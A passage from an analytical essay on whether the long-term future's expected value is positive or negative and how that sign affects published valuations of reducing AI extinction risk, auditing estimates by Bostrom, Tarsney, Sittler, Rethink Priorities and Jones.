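# Whether the long-term future is good or bad, and what that does to valuations of AI extinction risk

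## What an AI extinction-risk valuation measures and where the sign enters

An AI extinction-risk valuation estimates what it is worth to lower the probability that artificial intelligence causes human extinction. A funder can use it to compare AI safety work with other uses of the same money. Economists and philosophers have both produced such valuations, and the units vary. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates what share of consumption a benevolent planner would give up to eliminate the risk, and finds that it is substantial even in a scenario where the long-run risk looks almost negligible. Philosophers more often count lives. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. That makes at least 10^16 lives of normal length (ten thousand trillion), so cutting the risk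 by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives.

Turning a count of lives into a value requires an assumption about what those lives are worth on average. Bostrom supposes, as a simplification, that people's lives usually have some significant positive value. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, argues that the priority many people give to extinction risk depends on assuming that the expected value of human survival and expansion into space is highly positive. If the average value is negative instead, multiplying it by the number of lives gives an enormous negative total. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a well-known paper on the far future concedes that anyone who expects humanity's long-term survival to be bad on balance might judge near-term extinction the lesser evil.

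From here on, "the value of the future" means total wellbeing minus total suffering, suitably weighted, after the present generation if humanity survives. The sign of the future is whether the expected value of that total is positive or negative.

### Expected value, the total view and longtermism

Nobody knows which future will come about, so a valuation uses expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint on how little we know about the long-term future's value, illustrates this with two bets. The first wins a billion dollars on heads and loses a billion on tails, so its expected value is zero. In the second, the player draws a number from one to ten, losing ten dollars on a one and winning ten dollars on anything else. Its expected gain is eight dollars, which makes it the better bet despite the smaller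 stakes. The preprint uses this comparison to separate two claims that are usually made together, that the future's value is vast and that it is positive. The habitable planets and billions of years available to us are evidence only for the first claim.

Most of the large estimates also rest on the total view, on which an outcome is better the greater its sum of wellbeing, so adding a good life makes the world better. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that this view quite naturally implies that early extinction would be enormously bad. This follows much less clearly from views that value improving people's lives but not creating new ones. But the total view doesn't settle whether the sum is positive, since miserable lives lower it. Greaves also reports that some people accept the total view and still think early extinction would be good, because of what humans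 do to other species.

Longtermism is the view that the effects of our acts on the far future matter most, or nearly so, in deciding what is best. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend this view as "strong longtermism" and start the far future roughly a century after the decision. A pessimist can also be a longtermist. Greaves and MacAskill say their argument would hold even if the continuation of civilisation were bad in expectation, because AI might still lock in a long-lasting civilisation, which we could try to make better. But a pessimist can't use the argument to conclude that we should prevent extinction.

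### The formula

These ideas fit into one line:

value = D × (L + H − kS − U)

D is the cut in the probability of extinction that a programme brings about, in absolute terms. A programme that takes the risk from 5% to 4% has D = 0.01. (One could also describe this as a 20% reduction, and an analyst who enters 0.2 inflates the result twentyfold.)

The bracket is the value of survival compared with extinction. L is the remaining good life that people now alive would lose in an extinction. H and S are the expected happiness and suffering of all later beings if humanity survives, including animals and any digital minds. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* similarly separates the immediate deaths from the lost future generations when it considers the destruction of the planet, and it leaves open how much the rest of the biosphere is worth compared with the human population.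 On the total view, L is usually tiny compared with H. Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, for example, would be more than a million for each person alive today. But when H and kS nearly cancel, L may be most of the bracket's value.

k is the suffering weight, the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. Its size depends partly on how one draws the units. Anthis thinks there is no natural unit of either quantity and sets one unit of each equal, which amounts to k = 1. Someone who would want ten days of joy to make up for one day of comparably intense pain has k = 10.

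U is the replacement value, the value of what would exist if humans died out, such as AI systems, animals or a later civilisation. It is a net figure, with any suffering already weighted by k. The forum essay *Are existential risks just about humanity* motivates this term by pointing out that a catastrophe can destroy humanity's potential to bring about good outcomes without destroying the universe's potential for value. Greaves gives an extreme case in which an AI that feels nothing takes over, humans die out, and the AI goes on to create large numbers of other beings who live very well. U would then be large and positive. If whatever follows us mostly suffers, U is negative, and preventing extinction is worth more than the human future alone.

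Greaves defines the value of humanity's future as the amount of value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This single figure roughly combines the value of what humanity would do if it survived with the value of what any successors would do if it didn't. Estimating the two separately is clumsier, but it lets people who disagree find out whether they differ about human prospects or about the successors.

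### The result reverses

If H = 100, S = 10 and k = 1, and L and U are close enough to zero to ignore, the bracket is 90 and a programme with D = 0.01 is worth 0.9 units. If S is 110 instead and nothing else changes, the bracket is −10 and the programme is worth −0.1 units. The programme is still as effective at preventing extinction, but preventing extinction now counts as a harm in this valuation.

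The same arithmetic with other changes, L staying at zero and D at 0.01:

| Case | H | S | k | U | Bracket | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly happy future, nothing after extinction | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 90 | 0.9 |
| More suffering than happiness | 100 | 110 | 1 | 0 | −10 | −0.1 |
| Suffering weighs ten times as much | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Successors who do better than we would | 100 | 10 | 1 | 120 | −30 | −0.3 |
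| Successors who mostly suffer | 100 | 10 | 1 | −50 | 140 | 1.4 |

In the third row, k is at its break-even value. In the fourth, humanity's future is worth 90 but extinction still has the higher value, so the future and the valuation can have different signs.

The expected S can be about 110 even if the future will almost certainly be a happy one. Suppose there is a 99% chance that S is 10 and a 1% chance that it is 10,000, with H at 100 in both cases. The expected S is then 109.9, which is more than H, so the result is negative. The unlikely case is an s-risk, a risk of suffering on a scale far greater than any that has existed on Earth. The sign of the result can therefore depend on a small probability that nobody is in a good position to estimate.

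A bigger future doesn't make a negative value positive either. If humanity settles a thousand planets and life on each goes as it does in the second row, H and S both grow a thousandfold and the value falls from −10 to −10,000.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction here means the death of all humans, whether or not AI systems or other beings live on. Others define it differently, and *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper on the word, notes that whether we ought to prevent human extinction often depends on what we take humanity to be. Bostrom uses the word for all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Greaves argues that replacing Homo sapiens with another kind of being need not be a catastrophe, provided the new beings are intelligent and sentient. The narrow definition is compatible with both views. It puts any successors under U, where an analyst has to account for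 them.

An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of the good the future could have held. Bostrom lists three kinds besides extinction: humanity might stagnate and never reach technological maturity, reach maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair, or reach a promising state and then ruin it. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe even with billions of people alive.

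When it is unclear whether the future would be good or bad, it matters whether a valuation is about existential catastrophe or extinction. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where "value" is whatever we care about. This definition includes very bad futures, so averting an existential catastrophe is good almost by definition, because anyone who applies the label has already judged that the event makes things much worse. "Extinction" means only that humans are gone, and whether that is a loss depends on whether the future would have been better with them than without them. The paper also defines an "existential eucatastrophe" as an event that leaves much more expected value than there was before. Taken literally, this definition would include human extinction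 if the future were bad enough.

Unlike Cotton-Barratt and Ord, Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe. He grants that some might be relatively benign on some theories of value, and his definition doesn't require the outcome to be bad overall. This argument therefore fails: averting existential catastrophes is plainly good, and extinction is an existential catastrophe, so averting extinction is plainly good. We can rely on the first premise under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition and on the second under Bostrom's, but we can't rely on both under any single definition unless we already assume that the future is good. Greaves uses the badness of premature extinction as her yardstick for existential catastrophe, and acknowledges that the yardstick fails if premature extinction is not enormously bad.

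S-risks overlap with existential risks, but neither class contains the other. A painless extinction would be an existential catastrophe but not an s-risk. Greaves gives an example, which she says is unrealistic, of an s-risk that is not an existential risk. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all in torment, then dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. An AI that locked in a civilisation full of suffering would belong to both classes.

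The difference also affects which estimates can be used for D. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Some of that probability covers outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered. A programme that prevents such an outcome replaces one inhabited future with another, so its value is the difference in quality between the two, which the bracket above does not measure. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise authors to write "extinction risk" when that is what they mean.

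### Two doubts about sign

D can be negative too. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether particular policies make extinction more or less likely, and this is easily mistaken for a disagreement about the value of the future. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) examines whether a world trying to minimise total existential risk should prefer superintelligent AI to arrive soon or late. The surveyed researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress over the following five years would be best for humanity. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments of people who speak about AI risk and identifies five who see superintelligent AI as a remedy for existential threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Anyone they persuade will suspect that slowing AI down raises the total risk.

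All of these doubts are about D. Suppose an analyst gives a programme a 70% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point and a 30% chance of raising it by the same amount. Then D is 0.007 − 0.003 = 0.004, and the programme is worth two fifths of what it would be if it were sure to succeed. Better knowledge of AI systems, laboratories and governments could resolve this doubt, but it wouldn't help us judge whether the people saved, and their descendants, will have lives worth living. That second doubt is about the bracket, and it is the subject from here on. Mixing the two leads to odd results, because a negative D multiplied by a negative bracket gives a positive value. With a bracket of −10, a safety programme that raises the risk is counted as beneficial.

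The doubts are separate, but an analyst cannot always estimate D and the bracket separately and multiply their averages. For example, suppose governments cooperate well in half of all possible worlds. In those worlds the programme cuts the risk by two percentage points and the bracket is 90. In the other half the programme achieves nothing and the bracket is −90. The programme's expected value is 0.5 × 0.02 × 90 = 0.9. Multiplying the average D of 0.01 by the average bracket of zero would give zero, because it ignores the fact that the programme reduces risk only in the good worlds. H and S should therefore describe the futures in which the programme makes the difference between survival and extinction, which may be better or worse than the average future.

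### The order of work

An analyst who wants to treat the bracket with some care can go through it as follows:

1. Find out what value existing estimates give to an average future life, and whether their authors argued for it.
2. Decide whether future generations count at all. If they do not, L may be nearly all that is left.
3. Specify what would exist after an extinction caused by AI, and so estimate U.
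4. Make a first estimate of H and S from how people and animals fare today.
5. Revise it in the light of what future agents will want and be able to bring about.
6. Choose k.
7. Put a single probability on a good or bad future, if the evidence will bear one.
8. Use a range of probabilities if it will not.
9. Choose a decision rule for the case where the range includes both signs.
10. Separate what the programme does for survival from what it does for the quality of the future.
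11. Run the whole calculation for one actual programme, and report the answer together with the assumptions that would reverse it.

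## Finding the assumed sign in published long-term estimates

Few published estimates say outright that the future will be good. The assumption usually sits in the choice of unit, in an adjective, or in the range of inputs that the modeller happened to try. Four questions help to find it:

1. What does the estimate count? Nobody can live a negative number of years, so a total in lives or in years of civilisation comes out positive however those lives go. Units of welfare can fall below zero. A common one is the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which scores a year in full health as 1 and being dead as 0. Some versions of the scale give negative scores to states worse than death.
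2. Whose lives does it include? An estimate that leaves out animals and digital minds in effect assumes that human survival makes no difference to them.
3. Can the model return a negative value for survival itself? A quick test is to enter −1 wherever the model has the value of an average life or year, and to leave everything else alone. If there is no such place, the model has fixed the sign in advance. A negative output proves little by itself, because it may come from a project that failed.
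4. Do the authors say what they assume? A reader can replace a stated assumption with another one. An unstated one often survives in words such as "worthwhile", "flourishing" or "potential".

### Counting years and lives

Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, counts years of civilisation. According to *Axiological Cluelessness*, he puts humanity's expected lifespan at 10 billion years, so cutting a risk by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years. In his judgement, doubling how good things are over the same span would achieve at most a hundredth as much. The calculation leaves out how good each year is. The comparison also assumes that things are already going well, since doubling a negative total makes it worse.

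Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives is at the cautious end of his range because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run as software. *Axiological Cluelessness* groups him with Beckstead among those who assume the sign implicitly. That is slightly unfair, since Bostrom states his supposition that lives are usually good, but he never turns it into a number. His calculation treats the number of lives that would exist as the amount of value, so the result would still be 10^16 if the average life were half as good as he imagines, or bad.

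In the passage that *Axiological Cluelessness* quotes, Greaves and MacAskill say premature extinction is astronomically bad "assuming that on average people have lives of significantly positive welfare". On that assumption, if there would be 10^14 future lives, reducing extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. Their main estimate of 10^24 future lives raises the figure to ten quadrillion (10^16). The assumption determines the size of these figures as well as their sign. Counting a future life as equivalent to a life saved today requires the two to be about equally good. If the average future life were a tenth as good, the million would fall to 100,000. *Axiological Cluelessness* instead criticizes the estimate for counting only humans.

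Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimate the cost of saving a life-year by reducing biological extinction risk. Their formula is C/NLR, where C is the cost of the programme, N the risk over a century, L the number of life-years that extinction would destroy and R the fraction of the risk that the programme removes. They set L at 10^16. Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* quotes their figures for the other terms, which are $250 billion for C, between 1.6 × 10^-6 and 2 × 10^-2 for N, and at least 1% for R. With R at 1%, the formula gives about $1,560 per life-year at the lowest risk and 12.5 cents at the highest.

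The −1 test exposes a problem with this formula. If the average life-year is bad and an analyst makes L negative, the formula returns about −$1,560 per life-year. In a table of costs, that looks like a programme that saves money, even though the programme does harm. Cost per unit of benefit makes sense only when the benefit is positive. When the sign is in doubt, it is safer to report benefit per dollar, which is negative when the programme does harm.

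### Models with a place for quality

Tarsney's own model compares spending $1 million on vitamin A supplements for poor countries, which he values at 10,000 QALYs, with spending it on existential risk mitigation, which raises the probability of a surviving civilisation by p. The $1 million buys 20,000 hours of work on mitigation, or two trillionths of the 10^16 hours that humanity will work in the next thousand years. He assumes that the effect on the probability is a hundredth of that fraction, so p = 2 × 10^-14. The supplements are therefore the better use of the money unless survival is worth more than 10,000 / (2 × 10^-14) = 5 × 10^17 QALYs.

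The model passes the −1 test, because QALYs can be negative and a pessimist could set the value of each settled star below zero. Tarsney doesn't try this, but he comes close in a note on animals. He says one could argue that future civilisation would have either a net positive or a net negative effect on their welfare, and he sets the matter aside for simplicity. This amounts to assuming that animals on Earth fare about the same with or without us. Elsewhere, his policy is to choose empirical assumptions unfavourable to longtermism, such as a limit on how efficiently a civilisation can turn resources into value. Leaving out the negative case doesn't fit that policy when it comes to extinction. The omission matters less for longtermism as a whole, because he means the model to cover any lasting difference, including better institutions or moral values.

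The model that brings the sign into the open most clearly comes from a line of work by Toby Ord, David Thorstad and Tom Adamczewski. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, a paper that bibliographies also list under Adamczewski (2017), writes the value of the future as

V = Σ P(t) × N(t) × Q(t)

The sum runs over periods t, such as centuries. P(t) is the probability that humanity reaches period t, N(t) is the expected number of morally relevant beings, human or not, alive then, and Q(t) is the average value of their lives during that period.

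If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the expected duration of civilisation is (1 − r)/r centuries, which is 99 centuries at a risk of 1% and one century at 50%. A programme that removes a fraction f of this century's risk adds f centuries, whatever r is. A lower risk means a longer future to protect but fewer percentage points to remove, and the two effects cancel. Halving this century's risk therefore adds half a century of N × Q. That is half a century of good lives if Q is 1 and half a century of bad lives if Q is −1, although the effect on survival is the same.

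Sittler calls the positive sign an "implicit premise" of his earlier sections and names it future-optimism. He is unusual among the modellers here in stating this assumption plainly. Under the opposite view, future-pessimism, raising P(t) or N(t) would generally do more harm than good.

His formula can still give a positive total when the true expected value is negative, because it multiplies the average number of beings by their average quality. For example, if two worlds are equally likely, one might have 1 unit of population and a Q of +1, and the other 100 units and a Q of −0.5. Average population is 50.5 and average quality is +0.25, so the formula gives about +12.6. The true expected value is half of 1 plus half of −50, or −24.5. The error comes from assuming that population and quality are independent, an assumption Sittler states. He thinks they may well be positively correlated,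 with advanced technology making lives both more numerous and better, provided that most future beings have access to it.

Rethink Priorities, a think tank that compares ways of doing good, extended the model in Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, which lists six assumptions of the earlier versions and relaxes four. The extended model uses years instead of centuries, and value per year can stay constant, rise in a straight line or with the square or cube of time, or follow an S-shaped curve up to a ceiling. Combining these five paths with four patterns of risk gives twenty scenarios. The unit is one year of human value as of 2023, roughly 8 billion people at an average of 0.85 QALYs each.

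In one worked example, the annual risk of extinction is 0.2229% for a century, which adds up to a 20% chance, and 0.01% after that. A programme that halves the risk for five years raises the expected value of the next 10,000 years from about 5,116.5 to 5,145.2, measured in years of a world like ours, so the programme is worth about 28.6 such years. The result is multiplied by the value of each year, so if each year were worth −1, the programme would be worth −28.6.

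The formula would accept that input, and the accompanying software lets users enter any path. But all five paths start positive and never fall. Muñoz Morán also tabulates the value of a programme that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk, for all twenty scenarios and five lengths of effect. The hundred results span many orders of magnitude, and all are positive. His stated focus on "non-negative value" could mislead an auditor, because the phrase excludes projects that raise the risk rather than bad futures. At the end, he lists paths with negative value as a topic for later research.

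He also keeps the assumption that nothing of value exists after extinction, which sets the replacement value U at zero. He writes that relaxing this assumption would amount to changing the approach completely. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, a summary of the work, warns that risk reduction has vast value only in certain scenarios. Those scenarios differ in how risk and value develop over time, so the warning is about how much good survival would do.

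### A project that backfires in a future that stays good

In late 2023 Rethink Priorities released a cross-cause model, a software tool for comparing charitable projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Its estimates can be negative, so it appears at first to account for the negative case. Users enter ranges for the uncertain quantities, and the tool draws 150,000 random combinations of them. In most of these runs a safety project has no effect, in some it prevents an extinction, and in a few it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. With a long time horizon, the average of 150,000 runs varies between positive and negative, and it stabilizes only after billions of runs.

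All of those negative values come from backfiring. The documentation describes the benefit of risk mitigation as the difference it makes in years of human life lived. The tool converts this into the equivalent of disability-adjusted life-years averted per $1,000. A run in which the project wipes out humanity counts as a loss because the tool treats the missing years as good. In a discussion below the announcement, one of the developers writes that they don't try to handle the relative welfare of future beings and "just assume their welfare is the same as ours". He adds that this is probably pessimistic, so he seems to have thought the future might be better than the present.

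Rethink Priorities even describes a case in which the expected value of risk mitigation would be massively negative because projects were more likely to backfire in the worlds where humanity spreads fastest through space. In the notation of the first section, D is correlated with the size of the bracket, which stays positive.

The developers considered modelling welfare levels but decided against it because it made no large difference to the overall shape of the results. The time until extinction and the speed of expansion mattered far more. This is a fair reason to ignore small changes in welfare, since doubling the value of each life-year matters little when the result could be anything from a thousand to a billion billion life-years. But multiplying that value by −1 reverses what a donor should do while leaving the size of every result unchanged, so a sensitivity test that measures only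 changes in size will miss it.

The tool counts animals only in a separate module, for projects that improve conditions on farms. That module discounts their welfare by the probability that they are sentient and by how much they can feel. The far-future calculation counts only humans, so someone could use the tool to conclude that today's farmed animals matter a great deal and still get an extinction estimate that leaves out any animals living alongside us or after us.

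### Economists' estimates of 2025 and 2026

Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, brought the subject to an audience of economists in May 2026. His lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), sets out social welfare as

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

Here c_t is consumption at time t, u(c_t) is the utility people get from it, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and E is the expected value. S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. Extinction therefore makes every later term zero, and in the lecture this counts as the loss of everything that would have followed.

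The sign of W depends on the zero point of u. In most of economics that zero is arbitrary, because adding a constant to everyone's utility doesn't change how consumption paths rank. It matters once the formula includes S_t, because extinction then scores zero and survival is better only if its score is positive. If u is the natural logarithm of consumption, a common choice, then for a person who consumes $20,000 a year, u is about 9.9 when consumption is measured in dollars. When it is measured in units of $100,000, u is about −1.6, and extinction scores higher than survival under the same formula. An analyst therefore has to specify the level of consumption at which a life becomes worth living, because the general formula doesn't set one.

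The Australian Treasury lecture says that, on the total view, extinction destroys the value of "all the worthwhile lives" that might have followed, but it doesn't address what share of lives would be worthwhile. It does consider a negative total for animals, citing the philosopher Gary O'Brien for the view that most wild animals may have lives with more suffering than wellbeing, and that the total for animals on Earth may already be below zero. Sentient vertebrates may outnumber humans by between 1,000 and 100,000 to one. The lecture treats this suffering as a possible further reason for human survival, because future humans might relieve it. That could be right, but a full account would also include the animals that people farm and any wild ecosystems that settlers take to other planets.

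The same lecture includes two AI estimates from 2025. Jones (2025) asks how much society should spend to reduce AI's existential risk, starting from what people pay to lower their own chance of dying. On some of his assumptions, spending 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight, and his baseline for a purely selfish population is above 8%. These figures leave out the far future, so they don't depend on whether it is good or bad. Jones does assume that the lives of people now alive are worth continuing, but there is evidence for this, since people spend money to stay alive.

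*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Growiec and Prettner, considers futures ranging from explosive growth to human extinction. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, the representative person in some versions of the model would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI. So a technology can be bad on balance in this model, but because of the chance of extinction, which is the worst outcome in the range. The range doesn't include a future in which humanity survives but the world is worse than no world at all.

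### The results in one table

| Estimate | Unit | Whose lives | Can survival have negative value? | What the source says about the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beckstead | Years of civilisation | Humanity | No | Left implicit |
| Bostrom | Lives of normal length | Humans on Earth, in the cautious version | No | Supposes that lives are usually good |
| Greaves and MacAskill | Lives | Humans | Only if one drops a stated condition | Assumes significantly positive average welfare |
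| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Dollars per life-year | Humans | No, since the ratio stops making sense | Implicit in the formula |
| Tarsney | QALYs | Humans and possibly digital minds | Yes, but he doesn't try it | Sets the effect on animals aside |
| Sittler | Average value of a life per period | All morally relevant beings | Yes, through Q(t) | Names the premise and discusses its opposite |
| Muñoz Morán | Years of 2023 human value | Humans | In the formula, but in none of the twenty scenarios | Leaves negative paths to later research |
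| Rethink Priorities, cross-cause model | Years of human life, converted to a health unit | Humans, in the extinction module | No, only projects can go wrong | A developer says that future welfare equals ours |
| Leigh | Discounted utility | Humans, with animals discussed separately | Yes, depending on the zero of u | Speaks of "worthwhile lives" |
| Jones | Share of GDP | People now alive, in the figures above | The far future is left out | Relies on what people pay to stay alive |
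| Growiec and Prettner | Share of consumption | A representative person | Extinction is the bottom of the range | Implicit in the range of futures |

We can easily repair most of these estimates by writing the headline figure as a count multiplied by the average net value of the thing counted, and leaving that value open. Bostrom's result becomes 100 million × q, where q is the value of an average future life compared with a life we would save today. At q = 0.01 the result is still worth a million lives, which is why optimists can be vague about quality, but at q = −0.01 it is a loss of the same size. If the estimate left out animals or digital minds, their welfare has to go into q as well, or into a second product with its own count.

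### Reasons that authors give

Historical progress is the main argument for a positive sign. *Axiological Cluelessness* presents this argument before questioning it. People live longer than they used to, fewer children die of infectious disease, and more people have clean water, enough food and insulated housing. Violence may have declined too. The preprint also cites Peter Singer's idea that the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take into account, has widened from the tribe to all of humanity. Someone who projects these trends forward will expect later generations to live and behave better than we do.

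This is a justification, whatever its strength, because it would be weaker if the facts were different. The two sections on forecasting weigh the evidence for and against it. However, it has to support the claim that average welfare will stay significantly positive for about 100 million years in Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, a billion in Bostrom's and 10 billion in Beckstead's. The trends also concern humans, so they give more support to an estimate that counts only humans than to one that counts everybody.

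Another argument is based on what future agents will want. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* summarises one author's view that the expected value depends mainly on extreme outcomes, and that agents who try to produce as much value as possible are more likely than agents who try to produce its opposite. Very good futures would then be more likely than very bad ones. This would also justify the sign, if the claim about agents is true and nobody causes suffering on a comparable scale as a by-product of some other goal.

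### Causes that do not amount to reasons

Lives are much easier to count than to evaluate. An analyst can estimate how many people a planet could feed or how many stars a civilisation could reach, and multiply, but no such procedure exists for the welfare of people a million years from now. Tarsney says he uses existential risk as his working example mainly because it is especially easy to quantify. The cross-cause model also has detailed settings for the speed of expansion and the density of stars, but none for the welfare of the people who would live there. This difficulty explains why a careful author may discuss the number of future lives at length and their quality only in passing, though it has no bearing on whether those lives are good.

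The assumed positive sign also comes partly from definitions. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes the destruction of humanity's "potential for desirable future development". What Sittler calls the trivial model, V = (1 − R) × A, uses the same idea of potential, where R is the total risk of failure and A is the value of humanity reaching its full potential. A is therefore positive by definition. But if someone replaces R with the risk of extinction alone, 1 − R becomes the probability of survival, including survival into a permanent tyranny. The formula then multiplies that whole probability by A, which the definition does not justify.

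Authors also inherit models. Greaves and MacAskill trace their argument to Bostrom's 2003 work on settling space and to Beckstead's thesis. Sittler started from Ord's unpublished model, and Muñoz Morán built on Ord, Thorstad and Adamczewski and then advised on the cross-cause model. Working this way makes results comparable, but people relax an assumption only if somebody has written it down. Muñoz Morán lists six assumptions, the first being that each century has "some constant value", and he relaxes the word "constant". He doesn't list the assumption that the value is positive, even though Sittler had raised the point in the same line of papers. He also describes his simplest value paths as "standard" because earlier work used them. If five related models have the same sign, they are repeating one assumption, and readers should give it no more weight than if it had appeared once.

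Critics suspect that the field's outlook plays a part. *Democratising Risk* criticises what it calls the techno-utopian approach to existential risk, which it argues doesn't represent what most people want. It also says that abstract definitions and tools often hide moral and empirical assumptions, which can distort which risks researchers prioritise and which policies they recommend. The audit above supports part of this, at least for the sign. Self-selection could add to the effect, since someone who expects a very good future has more reason than a pessimist to spend a career on preventing extinction.

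The survival instinct may also bias these estimates. Sittler notes that it could keep future people from ending an existence that had become not worth living. It might also make it hard for an analyst to assign a negative value to humanity's future. This is speculation about motives, but if it is true, experts' tendency to assume a good future is weaker evidence than it looks. It would not weaken their arguments from progress and from the aims of future agents.

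## Deciding whether to count future generations at all

An analyst who can't tell whether the future will be good or bad can decide to count only the people alive now. H, S and U then drop out of the bracket, leaving D × L. With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point still saves 80 million lives in expectation.

### Jones's model

The most developed estimate of this kind comes from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2025). Jones assumes that AI will arrive and considers only the spending on making it safer.

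The value of a statistical life is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use roughly that figure. At this rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

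In the model, a representative person divides income between consumption c and mitigation x for a period of T years. At the end of the period, extinction either happens or doesn't, once and for all. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u is the utility of consumption, δ(x) is the risk that remains after spending x, V is the value of the life that the person still has ahead, and β discounts it by 1% a year. The risk depends on spending as follows:

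δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything. φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, N is the number of people paying, and α governs how quickly their money removes it. Jones sets α by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a whole year's GDP on it. In his baseline that fraction is a half, δ₀ is 1%, φ is also a half, and T is ten years. A year's GDP would therefore cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, which is not a very flattering assumption about safety research.

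A 40-year-old with $10 million worth of life ahead will have about $7.5 million worth left in ten years, or roughly 120 times annual consumption after discounting. Removing half a percentage point of risk is worth 0.5% of that, or 60% of a year's GDP. In the full model, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. When Jones changes one input at a time, the optimum stays above 5% in every case. It is 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%, and 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk.

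The finding about 1% of GDP comes from 10 million simulations that draw the inputs at random. The initial risk, for example, ranges from 0% to 2%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Spending at least 1% of GDP is optimal in 65.1% of the runs, and the average optimum is 8.1%. In 33.1% of the runs the best amount is zero, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose. Nobody has measured how much AI risk a year's GDP would remove, and for a reader who thinks safety spending is mostly wasted, the relevant runs are the third in which the best amount is zero. Still, current spending is so low that the case for spending more doesn't require very accurate inputs. Stanford GSB (2026) quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we’re spending now".

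### Giving future generations a negative value

Jones includes future generations by replacing V with V + W_F, where W_F is the value that people today place on the welfare of those who come later. This sum matches the bracketed expression in the first section, with V corresponding to L and W_F to H − kS − U.

In the baseline, W_F is zero. With what he calls modest altruism, he counts a future population as large as today's and values each life in it at twice V, since a newborn has more years ahead than a 40-year-old. Optimal spending rises to 29.5% of GDP. When he repeats the simulations with this W_F, 84.2% of the runs justify spending at least 1%.

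He doesn't try a negative W_F, so the figures below extend his model and are not from his paper. They come from solving his equation for optimal spending again with all of his baseline inputs but a smaller V + W_F.

| W_F | V + W_F | Optimal spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Jones's baseline) | V | 15.8% |
| −0.25 V | 0.75 V | 12.7% |
| −0.5 V | 0.5 V | 8.3% |
| −0.75 V | 0.25 V | 0.6% |
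| −V or lower | Zero or negative | 0% |

Halving the sum has the same effect as halving the value of a life, so the third row matches Jones's own result for a value of $5 million. Spending reaches zero when V + W_F falls to about 24% of V. Survival still has a positive value at that point, but the first dollar spent on mitigation is worth less than a dollar of consumption. Jones's simplified formula puts this threshold at a third of V. If W_F is below −V, survival counts as a loss. The optimal share doesn't reflect this, because spending can't fall below zero, so anyone who runs the model with a negative W_F should also report the sign of V + W_F.

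If the future population that counts is as large as the present one, spending to reduce extinction risk stops once the average future life is about 0.38 times as bad as Jones assumes it to be good. If that population is a thousand times larger, the threshold falls to 0.00038. The welfare of people alive today can therefore outweigh a slightly bad future only if the analyst gives later generations little weight.

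A W_F of zero can mean either that future people don't count, which is a moral position, or that they do count but the good and bad are expected to cancel, which is a forecast. Jones means the first, but he also says that placing value on future generations would of course raise the amount. That treats his baseline as a lower bound, which it is only if the future is good. Somebody who doubts this can accept the 15.8% as an answer about people now alive, but not as a cautious answer once future people are counted.

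### Cost-benefit analysis by governments

Jones leaves out later generations to keep his estimate conservative. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give a political reason for leaving them out. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using published estimates of the danger from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they infer that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within the next decade.

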